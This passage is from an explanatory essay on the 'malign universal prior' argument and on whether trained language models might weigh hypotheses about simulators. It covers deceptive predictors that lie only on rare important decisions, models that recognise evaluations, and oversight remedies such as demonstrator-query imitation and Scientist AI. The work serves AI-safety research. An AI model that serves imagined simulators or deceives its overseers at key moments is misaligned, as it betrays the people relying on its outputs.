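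Another reply relies on approximating the universal prior from below. A computer runs the first $N$ programs for $N$ steps each and adds up the weights of those that have produced the data. The total rises towards the true value as $N$ grows. One reader who worked through this procedure came to agree with Christiano. While $N$ is small, the agents' program contributes nothing because their universe hasn't had time to produce them. A user with vastly more computing power can make $N$ large enough for the agents to leave a message, which then changes the total.

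However, no computation can determine how close such an approximation is to the true prior at any stage. The reader's example also implies that agents would have no influence on an approximation small enough for us to run. Another commenter estimated that if every atom tested one program in each shortest meaningful unit of time until the end of the universe, the search would cover only programs up to about 800 bits long. That would include the agents' 270-bit program from the last section, but the program would have only one of those units of time to simulate billions of years.

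Considering only programs up to a fixed length and running time avoids the uncomputability. This version keeps a useful guarantee, since its total extra surprise is limited by the length of the best program within those bounds. But a realistic time limit excludes simulations of both our universe and the agents', because they take far too long to run. The remaining programs would be fast prediction methods. The guarantee doesn't rule out that these programs have aims, because a program can predict well for a long time and give deliberately false predictions for only a few decisions.

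nostalgebraist's objection works against the literal picture of agents who watch someone run Solomonoff induction. It is weaker against agents who reason roughly about what an ideal predictor would conclude. The dispute that remains is about how much an idealized theory tells us. The commenter with the ten experts compared it to measuring an algorithm by its worst-case running time, which is often a good guide to practice even though it ignores a lot. For nostalgebraist, an idealization is useful only after somebody has checked that what it leaves out is small, and here it leaves out the entire cost of computation.

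### Whether belief in the simulators is a mistake

A predictor that weighs the evidence properly and concludes that it is probably in a simulation may be right, contrary to the assumption behind all of these objections that something has gone wrong if the agents gain weight. A commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggested that the argument shows that reality is malign, and that the remedy is to build agents that use the same prior and can cope with this. Cole Wyeth, a researcher in universal induction, used to hold a similar view. He explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) that he thought that if sound reasoning predicted interference by simulators, people should expect it too, so it wasn't really an attack.

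In her review of Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy also denies that the universal prior is to blame, but she still considers the result a flaw. She thinks any reasoner is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, can work out what kinds of civilization exist in other universes, and is *cartesian*, meaning that its hypotheses are directly about its own observations. Such a reasoner must explain both the world and why it observes the world from one particular place.

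She tells a story about a highly intelligent being that wakes up in a circle of wizards who beg it to save their world. It soon understands their physics completely but can't explain why it is this being instead of a wizard or a milkmaid. Then it realizes that civilizations in other universes would have reason to simulate exactly this point of view, since the fate of the world depends on the being. The simulation hypothesis adds nothing to its understanding of physics, but accounts for its position so well that it starts to serve the simulators.

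A milkmaid in the same world would find the hypothesis much less convincing, because nobody would go to such trouble to influence her. So two reasoners could know the same physics and follow the same rule, yet disagree about whether their world is a simulation. This is a good reason to suspect a flaw, though people who think copies count as evidence could reply that the two are in different situations.

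Steven Byrnes, another researcher, doubted in the comments that any such argument could make him more than 95% confident. Kosoy answered that this might only reflect how little anyone knows about other universes, and that the case for the simulation hypothesis would be much stronger if it predicted the exact value of a physical constant that nothing else explained. She accepts that a reasoner should believe in simulators on evidence of that kind, but she objects to a belief that rests only on the reasoner's position.

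Her remedy is a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism, whose hypotheses describe the universe without bridge rules. The simulators would then have to gain probability by explaining the laws of physics, where they have no obvious advantage. Christiano agreed that this removes one of their advantages but thought they would keep others, such as their focus on important decisions. A common safeguard is for a system to act only when all its plausible hypotheses agree. He pointed out that this fails if the true explanation is less than about a billionth as probable as the simulators', so the remedy has to bring the true explanation within 30 bits of theirs.

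### Doing without the universal prior

David Matolcsi (2024) goes further in separating the danger from Solomonoff induction. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, he says that the universal prior is "not particularly load-bearing" and that a more general argument can replace it. He argues that agents elsewhere could influence a reasoner that takes simulations seriously, even if it doesn't weight hypotheses by program length.

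A discussion under Wyeth's post describes how this could work. Suppose a reasoner concludes that 99.9% of its copies are in simulations run by a civilization that rewards obedience. It will obey, even if it cares only about the local effects of its actions. It doesn't need to be willing to bargain with distant agents, because it believes that the civilization is probably running the world it is in. Any prior that gives too much weight to some universes would let their inhabitants exploit the error.

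Wyeth answered that experience would correct such a prior, since the reasoner would notice when promised rewards didn't appear. Threats could stay effective for longer, because a reasoner that always obeys never learns whether the simulators would have carried them out. His critic pointed out that the first broken promise might come too late, for example after the reasoner had handed over power. The general argument doesn't depend on bit counts, but it requires that the reasoner consider simulations and that the simulators' wishes be predictable. If many civilizations wanted different things, their incentives could cancel out.

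Some readers hoped that a better decision theory would protect the reasoner by letting it refuse, as in the blackmail argument discussed earlier. But every decision theory needs a description of the situation, and that description comes from the prior. A reasoner with a malign prior would find that most actions seem to lead to disaster, and it wouldn't see this belief as an attack. It could ignore the belief only if it had another source of beliefs that it trusted more.

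### Why Wyeth changed his mind

Wyeth now thinks the universal prior makes an identifiable mistake by not representing the predictor as a computer inside the world it predicts. The prior gives serious weight to the possibility that its data come from inside a star or a cloud of dust, and it doesn't favor places where something is making predictions. We can dismiss stars and dust clouds immediately because we know that whatever reasons about our universe is part of it.

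This mistake helps the agents because they care only about decision-makers. They skip the stars and dust clouds when they look through our universe for data to copy, so their program needs few additional bits to locate our planet, while the plain explanation must use bits to specify the location. In the last section's example, the agents led by 30 bits. If knowing that the data go to a working predictor shortened the plain explanation by 40 bits, the agents would instead trail by 10, making their explanation about a thousand times less likely than the plain one. The 40-bit figure is invented, but the example shows how a fact that seems too obvious to mention could decide which explanation is favored.

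Wyeth still has many reservations. The agents' universe has to be simple, contain life that comes to control it, and produce a civilization that cares about universes it can never visit. If several such universes exist, their inhabitants also have to want similar things or coordinate. Even then, he doesn't expect the predictor to start by giving their explanation far more weight than the alternatives, and he thinks the explanation loses weight over time. A moment is an attractive target for interference only if it has a short description, and few do. For example, fewer than 2.1 million moments can have descriptions of 20 bits or less. As ordinary moments accumulate without interference, the predictor learns that interference is rare, though this happens slowly and offers little reassurance just before an important decision.

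He compares the argument to a claim that a thinking being must have a creator who also thinks. He guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign "in practice", and he isn't sure that the question matters for AI safety.

Another reviewer of Xu's essay had also connected the problem to the predictor's place in the world. Solomonoff induction is guaranteed to eventually predict well only when a program can generate the data. The guarantee can fail when the data depend on the predictor's own outputs, because the predictor is uncomputable. The reviewer concluded that the malign agents would disappear under a proper theory of predictors that are part of the worlds they predict. Christiano wasn't convinced. He thought the same problem would return if the predictor used a *reflective oracle*, a mathematical device that lets agents reason consistently about one another. Agents could still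 lie only on important decisions for which nobody ever learns the right answer.

### The choice of machine

All the bit counts also depend on which of infinitely many universal computers is chosen as $U$. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* calls it confusing that a supposed formalization of Occam's razor has this free parameter, and asks whether complexity might be subjective.

The standard answer is that the choice changes program lengths only by a limited amount. If a translator from machine $V$ to machine $U$ takes $c$ bits, then for every string $x$

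$$K_U(x)\leq K_V(x)+c$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$. With enough data, this constant stops mattering. But a translator could easily take hundreds of bits, and the agents' lead in the earlier example was only 30. One reasonable choice of machine could put them far ahead and another could put them far behind. Eventual agreement between the machines is little help to a user who has to rely on a prediction before then.

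The philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2022 that defenders of Solomonoff prediction face a related tension. They answer the charge of arbitrariness by saying that versions of the prior based on different universal Turing machines converge as data accumulate, and the charge of uncomputability by saying that computable approximations exist. But computable approximations don't always converge, so a computable predictor may lack the convergence that was supposed to make the choice of machine harmless.

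Changing the machine is a limited defence, because a new machine makes some universes more complicated and others simpler, and so may replace one group of agents with another. To avoid this, a user would have to pick a machine that favours the plain explanation, with short descriptions for our physics and for the place where our data are collected. That amounts to building in the assumption of a fixed physical camera. This might be sensible, but the resulting prior would no longer be universal in the intended sense.

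### Malign but unimportant

Some people accept the argument but aren't worried by it. Charlie Steiner titled a 2022 post *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal.* Christiano himself has said that the problem is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. He argues that a system whose hypotheses contain agents much cleverer than itself is using its resources badly, because it could use the computation that runs those agents to improve its own reasoning. Developers would want to avoid this even if the agents were friendly, because the system would be less capable than it could be.

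Kosoy disagreed, arguing that a predictor can be influenced by the agents without running them. It could use a general theory of which civilizations exist and what they want, much as an economist can predict a market without simulating every trader. This would waste no computation. Christiano agreed that this would be better, but still thought it a roundabout way to learn about the world. He thought a good reasoner would directly apply whatever methods made the imagined agents successful.

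The arguments about output channels, honest search programs and the choice of machine are disagreements about bit counts. Somebody who fixed a machine and could measure the programs could resolve them, but present estimates are tens of bits too rough. nostalgebraist's objection and the argument about wasted resources concern computation, and the details of a real predictor could settle much of the dispute. Kosoy, Matolcsi and Wyeth mainly argue about what good reasoning is. Measurement will not settle whether a predictor should treat its own importance as evidence that somebody is simulating it, so developers who build a general inductor would have to take a position on that.

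## Whether trained networks would weigh such hypotheses

Developers training a language model choose the data, the network's design and a measure of error, but they don't write down a prior. *Gradient descent* then repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. The argument about agents in other universes therefore matters for a real predictor only if training happens to produce something that considers whether its data might come from a simulation.

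### Two rules that fit the same data

A network could learn a *fixed physical camera*, a model in which its data come from one collection process in the physical world. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, that process collects whatever appeared on certain websites between 2015 and 2022. The model can still leave details uncertain, such as which website a page came from or how strict the filter was. But it gives no weight to sources outside the physical world, so it never predicts what a simulator would show next.

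The other possibility is the general inductor of the last two sections, which weighs simulated sources along with physical ones.

The two rules make the same predictions for nearly every document. They differ only when the inductor expects a simulator to change something. Unless simulators have already interfered with the training data, no training document can show which rule the network has learned.

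A fixed camera would block the two routes that no prompt can block: simulations run by later AIs and agents inside programs. It would not block a concealed AI, because that AI is part of the physical world whose text the camera records. It would also let through text planted by a later AI, if that text appeared on the websites the camera records.

### The case that the inductor is simpler

Hubinger and colleagues think the general inductor is probably the simplest way for a predictor to model its camera. Any predictor has to extend its model of data collection to cases that training never covered, such as two companies scraping different parts of the web, or nobody being left to scrape anything. A fixed camera needs a rule for these cases and a restriction that excludes simulated sources. The inductor needs neither, because it only infers which of all possible data streams it is receiving.

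They also compare both with a deceptive agent, a network that predicts well during training only so that it can gain power later. This agent needs no rule about cameras, because it can work out in each situation which output serves its aims, but it does need some way to tell how well those aims are being met. An agent that wants paperclips, for example, has to track the number of paperclips, which is a kind of camera too. They therefore expect the outcome to depend on which camera takes the least information to specify.

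Once a network has a good model of the world, the goal "predict the next token" takes hardly any further description, while "satisfy human preferences" takes a great deal. The paper concludes that deception is less of a worry for predictors than for systems with more complicated goals, though still a worry.

The weak point is the notion of simplicity. "Consider every possible source" is a short instruction in English, but a network would need a lot of machinery to carry it out. The network may already have most of what it needs to model a physical camera, because its training text describes web crawlers, archives and datasets. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say that the camera should be just another fact about the world, and that the difficulty is how the network generalizes it. They expect that settling the matter will require examining the inside of real networks.

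### What training rewards

Suppose a predictor gives a weight of $\varepsilon$ to simulators replacing the next document with one of their own. If they never do, this raises its training loss by about $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ per document, or roughly $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. At a weight of 1%, the increase is 0.01 per document, which training would soon reduce. At one in a billion, the increase is far too small to affect training.

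Modelling simulators also never improves a prediction about unaltered text. At best, the predictor correctly concludes that the simulators won't alter the page, and its prediction stays the same. Using that capacity to model chemistry or the habits of newspaper editors would lower the loss, so training would not favour a special mechanism for thinking about simulators.

But a network might be able to consider such hypotheses anyway. Its training data includes discussion of the simulation argument, and a system that can follow arguments in general can follow that one. Training also neither strengthens nor weakens an expectation that simulators will wait for one important moment, so what the network does at such a moment depends on how it generalizes.

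### What a penalty on running time does

Real networks also have limited time to compute, which the universal prior ignores. The *speed prior*, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, takes time into account. In one standard form, it divides each program's weight by its running time:

$$S(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

Here $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps program $p$ takes to output the data $x$. Doubling the running time halves the weight, just as adding one bit to the program does.

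This changes the comparison from the earlier example, in which the agents' program had 270 bits and the plain explanation had 300. Suppose simulating our universe up to the present takes $10^{100}$ steps, and the agents' program takes a quadrillion times as many because it has to run the agents' universe, including their simulation of ours. A third program uses 500 bits of fast prediction rules and simulates no universe. All of these numbers are invented.

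| Explanation | Program length in bits | Steps | Cost of the steps in bits | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast prediction rules | 500 | $10^{9}$ | 30 | 530 |
| Our universe and its camera | 300 | $10^{100}$ | 332 | 632 |
| Agents who simulate our universe | 270 | $10^{115}$ | 382 | 652 |

The speed prior reverses the universal prior's ranking of these programs. The agents lead the plain explanation by 30 bits under the universal prior but trail it by 20 under the speed prior, where the fast rules lead it by 102. The rules keep that lead only while they predict well. If they lose a hundredth of a bit per page compared with the plain explanation, the lead is gone after about 10,000 pages.

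The speed prior wouldn't rule the agents out, because its penalty grows only with the logarithm of the running time, and they could regain influence if they found a much faster way to simulate us. A network is more strictly limited because it performs a fixed amount of computation for each token. That is far too little to simulate a universe, even with the extra steps it gets from writing out its reasoning.

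This limit rules out agents that the predictor would have to simulate in full. It is much less effective against a predictor that reasons roughly about what simulators would want, like the economist in Kosoy's comparison. It also gives the plain explanation no advantage, since a network can't run that either. A real network has to use shortcuts for everything, so whether it would weigh such hypotheses depends on which shortcuts it learns.

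A developer might instead penalize the size of the network. In a *circuit*, a network of simple components that each operate once, size limits both the length of the description and the total computation. Hubinger's 2019 post *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* argues that choosing the smallest circuit for a task would not always exclude hidden aims, because under certain assumptions the smallest circuit for some tasks is deceptive. The argument does not establish how common such tasks are or whether predicting text is one of them.

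The 2023 paper describes a related failure in a predictor that manages its resources well. To solve a subproblem, the predictor might search through possible algorithms and run the best one it finds, which could have aims of its own. An AI that shared our goals would want to avoid this, but a pure predictor would have no such preference because it cares only about its output. Hubinger and colleagues suggest having the model do more of its reasoning in written steps, so that no single pass through the network is powerful enough to contain such a search.

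### Networks trained on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, a team at Google DeepMind trained networks to approximate Solomonoff induction. The team wrote random programs in a language with seven instructions and trained the networks to predict the programs' output. Each program could run for 1,000 steps, use 200 memory cells and print up to 256 symbols. Training took 500,000 rounds of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences in all.

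In theory, if a network learns to predict the output of randomly drawn programs as well as possible, its predictions must match the average of all those programs' predictions, weighted by how likely each program was to be drawn and how well it fits the data so far. With no limits on program length, running time or the network's abilities, the result would be Solomonoff induction.

The team compared several kinds of network in three sizes. Larger networks generally did better, and all of them beat a rough benchmark calculated from the programs themselves, which the networks never saw. On a simpler kind of data, in which each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones, the largest transformer almost exactly matched the known ideal predictor. Transformers trained on random programs did slightly better on other tasks, such as reversing strings, but did badly on sequences four times longer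 than those in training.

These results make it plausible that an ordinary network can learn to weigh many programs at once, but they don't show that it would give weight to programs that contain agents. A program with 200 memory cells and 1,000 steps has time for about five operations per cell, which is hardly enough to run a small Game of Life, let alone one in which agents evolve. And 64 million is about $2^{26}$, so a program with a probability of $2^{-270}$ would practically never come up in training. To give such a program its theoretical weight, the network would have to generalize from much simpler programs.

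*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) takes the idea further, using the same theory to argue that pre-training on the output of random computations is feasible. Papers disagree about whether ordinary language models approximate Solomonoff induction. *Learning Universal Predictors* suggests that their ability to learn from examples in a prompt could be a sign that they do so roughly, but it can't guarantee that even its own networks are universal predictors. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison.

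### Good on average, unreliable after a rare prompt

Even a network extremely close to the ideal predictor might behave quite differently from it when somebody describes a world without AI. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, studied how much such a small gap can matter. Let $\eta$ be the network's expected total extra surprise, in bits, compared with an ideal predictor that averages over many possible sources. The expectation is over all of these sources. Let $w$ be the prior weight of one of them.

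They prove that when the data come from that source, the network's extra error can be as large as about $\eta/w$, even though the average over all sources, weighted by their priors, is only about $\eta$. A network with a very low average error can therefore be very wrong in a rare case.

The proof uses a prompt to which the ideal predictor assigns a low probability, say one in a million. Suppose the network matches the ideal predictor everywhere except after this prompt, where it outputs 1,000 random ones and zeros. Each random bit adds at most one bit of surprise, so the average total rises by at most $0.000001\times 1000=0.001$ bits. This is too little to notice, even though a user who writes that prompt gets 1,000 symbols of noise.

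Prompts about worlds without AI are rare almost by design. Solomonoff induction is therefore a much weaker guide to how a language model would respond to them, even though these are the prompts the user cares about. If we learned that a model closely approximates Solomonoff induction on ordinary text, we couldn't conclude that it would hand control to the agents after such a prompt, or that it would predict a human researcher.

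Li and Teng also show that if no source is more than $C$ times as common in use as it was in training, the average error is at most of the order of $\log C + C\eta$. Developers can lower $C$, and so this bound, by adding examples of important but rare cases to the training data. Here, they would need real text from a world whose chip factories are gone, which nobody has. Reports of real disasters, or pages from before the first computers, are about the closest substitutes.

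### Models that suspect a test

Hubinger and colleagues note that a model would predict its training text better if it represented how developers select that text, though they expect this to matter much less in pre-training than in reinforcement learning, where the model acts in the world. A reader, Jacob Pfau, replied that the benefit should grow as developers clean their data more thoroughly.

There is good evidence that current models form such hypotheses about their input. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given one random example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the people in the study and 50% for guessing.

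Models also mention, without being asked, that they might be in a test. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor. This is a lower bound on how often the model considered the possibility, since it may not have mentioned it every time.

A model that has learned to recognize tests might well treat the reports about the chip factories as made up. That would lower the posterior probability of a concealed AI, as explained earlier, but the user would get a continuation of a fictional scenario instead of research from the predicted world.

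None of this shows that models believe in simulators. Language models learn about tests in training, and test questions have recognizable features, such as neat scenarios and obvious temptations. A model can notice these without considering how many copies of itself exist or what a distant civilization might want from it. A model that suspects a test expects a grader to read its answer, whereas anthropic capture requires it to expect somebody to change the text it is predicting. The models in these studies had also gone through much further training as assistants, so their remarks may be weak evidence about a pure predictor.

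The results do show that a network's behaviour can depend on its estimate of where a text came from. This makes it harder to dismiss the general inductor on the grounds that networks only learn word patterns. A decisive experiment would need a case where a physical source and a simulated one lead to different predictions, and ordinary documents don't provide such a case.

### Building a camera into the predictor

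Since no prompt can exclude a simulation, a developer worried about simulators has to change the predictor itself. The simplest suggestion from Hubinger and colleagues is to collect the training data as straightforwardly as possible, because a physical camera that is easier to describe competes better with both the inductor and the deceptive agent.

This conflicts with some of the other proposals. A detector that removes AI-written text makes the camera more complicated, because a full description has to include the detector's quirks. A cut-off date with exceptions for reprinted books also complicates the camera. Developers might have to choose between a camera that lets through little AI text and one that a network will learn correctly.

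Hubinger and colleagues also suggest splitting the predictor in two. One network would predict what happens in the world, and a smaller one, the camera model, would turn a description of the world into the text the camera would record. Developers could train the camera model with a strong penalty on computation, which might make it hard for it to become a general inductor, because it would have no time to weigh many possible sources. The first network would still need a way to pass on its description of the world, and developers would have to make sure the camera model learned the right translation.

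Developers could use interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, to check whether any of this had worked. Hubinger and colleagues hope for tools that would show whether a model represents its cameras as physical objects. With very good tools, developers could train directly for the right kind of camera. The researchers think training has a reasonable chance of going well by default, so weaker tools might be enough to check that it was on course.

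A small experiment, like the earlier ones with planted hidden states, could test for a general inductor. Researchers could train a network on text from two sources, where the second copies the first except after a rare signal, then look inside it for a belief about which source produced the text. Finding one would show that networks can track copied sources when copying matters in training. A model's belief in simulators who have not yet interfered would be much harder to find, since nobody would know what to look for.

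Checking the output is a weaker safeguard. People can test whether a predicted history is consistent with how the world usually changes, but they can't compare it with the truth, because the predicted world doesn't exist. The paper cautions against relying on such checks with a deceptive model, which could give a false answer when it matters and go undetected if nobody checks that answer.

### Asking a person when the leading models disagree

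Another approach accepts that some of the predictor's hypotheses may be malign and stops them from acting alone. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an algorithm that learns to imitate a person, the *demonstrator*, who is available to take over at any time. It starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and repeats the following steps:

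1. It ranks the models by their current weight and keeps those at the top. A model stays in the top set if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where $\alpha$ is a small number that the developers choose.
2. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to the demonstrator choosing that action.
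3. It chooses an action with these probabilities. They usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to choose instead.
4. If the demonstrator chose, it updates the models' weights by Bayes' rule. Its own choices don't count as evidence.

Suppose the top set contains only two models, and the next step is to recommend either a sound method or a flawed one. The honest model assigns a 99% probability to the demonstrator choosing the sound method. The other model, a program whose agents have predicted correctly until now, assigns 99% to the flawed method. The lower of the two models' probabilities is 1% for each method, so the algorithm queries the demonstrator 98% of the time. If the demonstrator picks the sound method, the agents' program loses almost all of its weight. An ordinary predictor that gave the agents' program a billion times the weight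 of the honest model would have recommended the flawed method.

When an ordinary predictor samples an article, a single altered word strengthens the program that produced that word. In this algorithm, the person supplies the true continuation when the models disagree, and words the algorithm chose itself don't strengthen the model that favoured them.

The guarantee depends on the true model of the demonstrator being in the top set. Let $\pi(a)$ be the true probability of action $a$, and $\theta$ the probability that the algorithm asks for help. The lowest probability in the top set can't be greater than $\pi(a)$, so the total chance that action $a$ happens is at most

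$$\pi(a)+\theta\,\pi(a)=(1+\theta)\,\pi(a)$$

The algorithm therefore never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take. As it asks for help less often, its behaviour approaches the demonstrator's. The small factors of $1+\theta$ can build up over a long run, so Cohen and colleagues prove a separate bound on the probability of any disastrous course of events. This bound shrinks as those events become less likely under the demonstrator, but only very slowly.

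If $w$ is the prior weight of the true model, the probability that it ever leaves the top set is at most $\alpha/w$. With $\alpha$ a hundred times smaller than $w$, this is at most 1%. The price is more requests for help. Over an unlimited time, the expected sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking is at most

$$|\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions. This means that requests become rarer, though they may never stop entirely.

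The bound is enormous for realistic values. If the true model has a weight of one in a billion and there are only two possible actions, it is about $5\times 10^{43}$. In practice the algorithm may do far better. In the paper's example, it imitates a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. There are about half a million possible models of her, and $\alpha$ is $10^{-14}$. If all the models start with equal weight, the bound is about $2\times 10^{50}$. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, no client left, and the algorithm requested help about 487 times per run, or on roughly 4% of the steps on which a client wanted a recommendation.

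Cohen and colleagues say that one of the main weaknesses is that the list must contain a true model. No program will match a real person exactly. They hope that a good approximation would be enough, but they don't prove it. The developers also have to choose $\alpha$ without knowing $w$. Limiting the list to fast programs makes the algorithm computable and removes programs that run whole universes, but it also makes the list less likely to include an accurate model of a person.

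If the assumption holds, the algorithm blocks both simulators and agents inside programs, because the honest model can veto their proposals. It also largely avoids the concealed AI in a predicted world, since the developers know the person it imitates, though an AI in our own world could still manipulate that person. But the algorithm can't continue the journal from the world without chip factories, because nobody can ask a researcher in that world what to write next. The developers would have to imitate researchers who exist instead.

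### Leaving simulators out of the prior

The veto works only if the honest model's weight is not too far below the simulators'. Kosoy's prior without bridge rules could narrow that gap.

The two remedies would work well together. When $\alpha$ is a fixed fraction of $w$, the bound on requests for help grows with the fourth power of $1/w$, so a better prior that raised the honest model's weight from one in a billion to one in a hundred would shrink the bound by a factor of $10^{28}$.

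The prior needs a principled way to tell a program that computes our universe and reads out a camera from one in which agents choose the output. Deleting every hypothesis that contains a simulation would also delete the first program, which is itself a simulation of our universe and is the one we want to keep. Kosoy's approach separates the two by having hypotheses describe only the physical universe, so it mainly addresses agents in other universes. It is less clear that it would exclude simulations run by our own descendants, since these would be events in the physical future that the prior is supposed to describe.

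### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes *Scientist AI*, a system that explains the world without acting in it. It consists of a world model, which generates theories that would explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both express their uncertainty. The system is meant to have no goals at all, whereas a language model that imitates people can also imitate their goals.

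The system's main attraction for the problem of hidden authors is that a user could ask what is true instead of how a text continues. For example, the user could ask how likely it is that an AI wrote the missing article, as with the honest reporter discussed earlier. If the system also let the user assume that no AI existed, it would close the routes through concealed AIs and planted text. But like the omniscient narrator, it would have to treat that assumption as a fact about the world, not about what people believe.

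A world model that looks for simple theories of its data still needs a prior. If that prior favours theories in which a simulator or an agent inside a program chose the data, even an honest system will report them. Its developers would again have to build in a physical camera or a prior like Kosoy's. The advantage over an ordinary language model is that people could read such a theory and its probability before relying on an answer that came from it.
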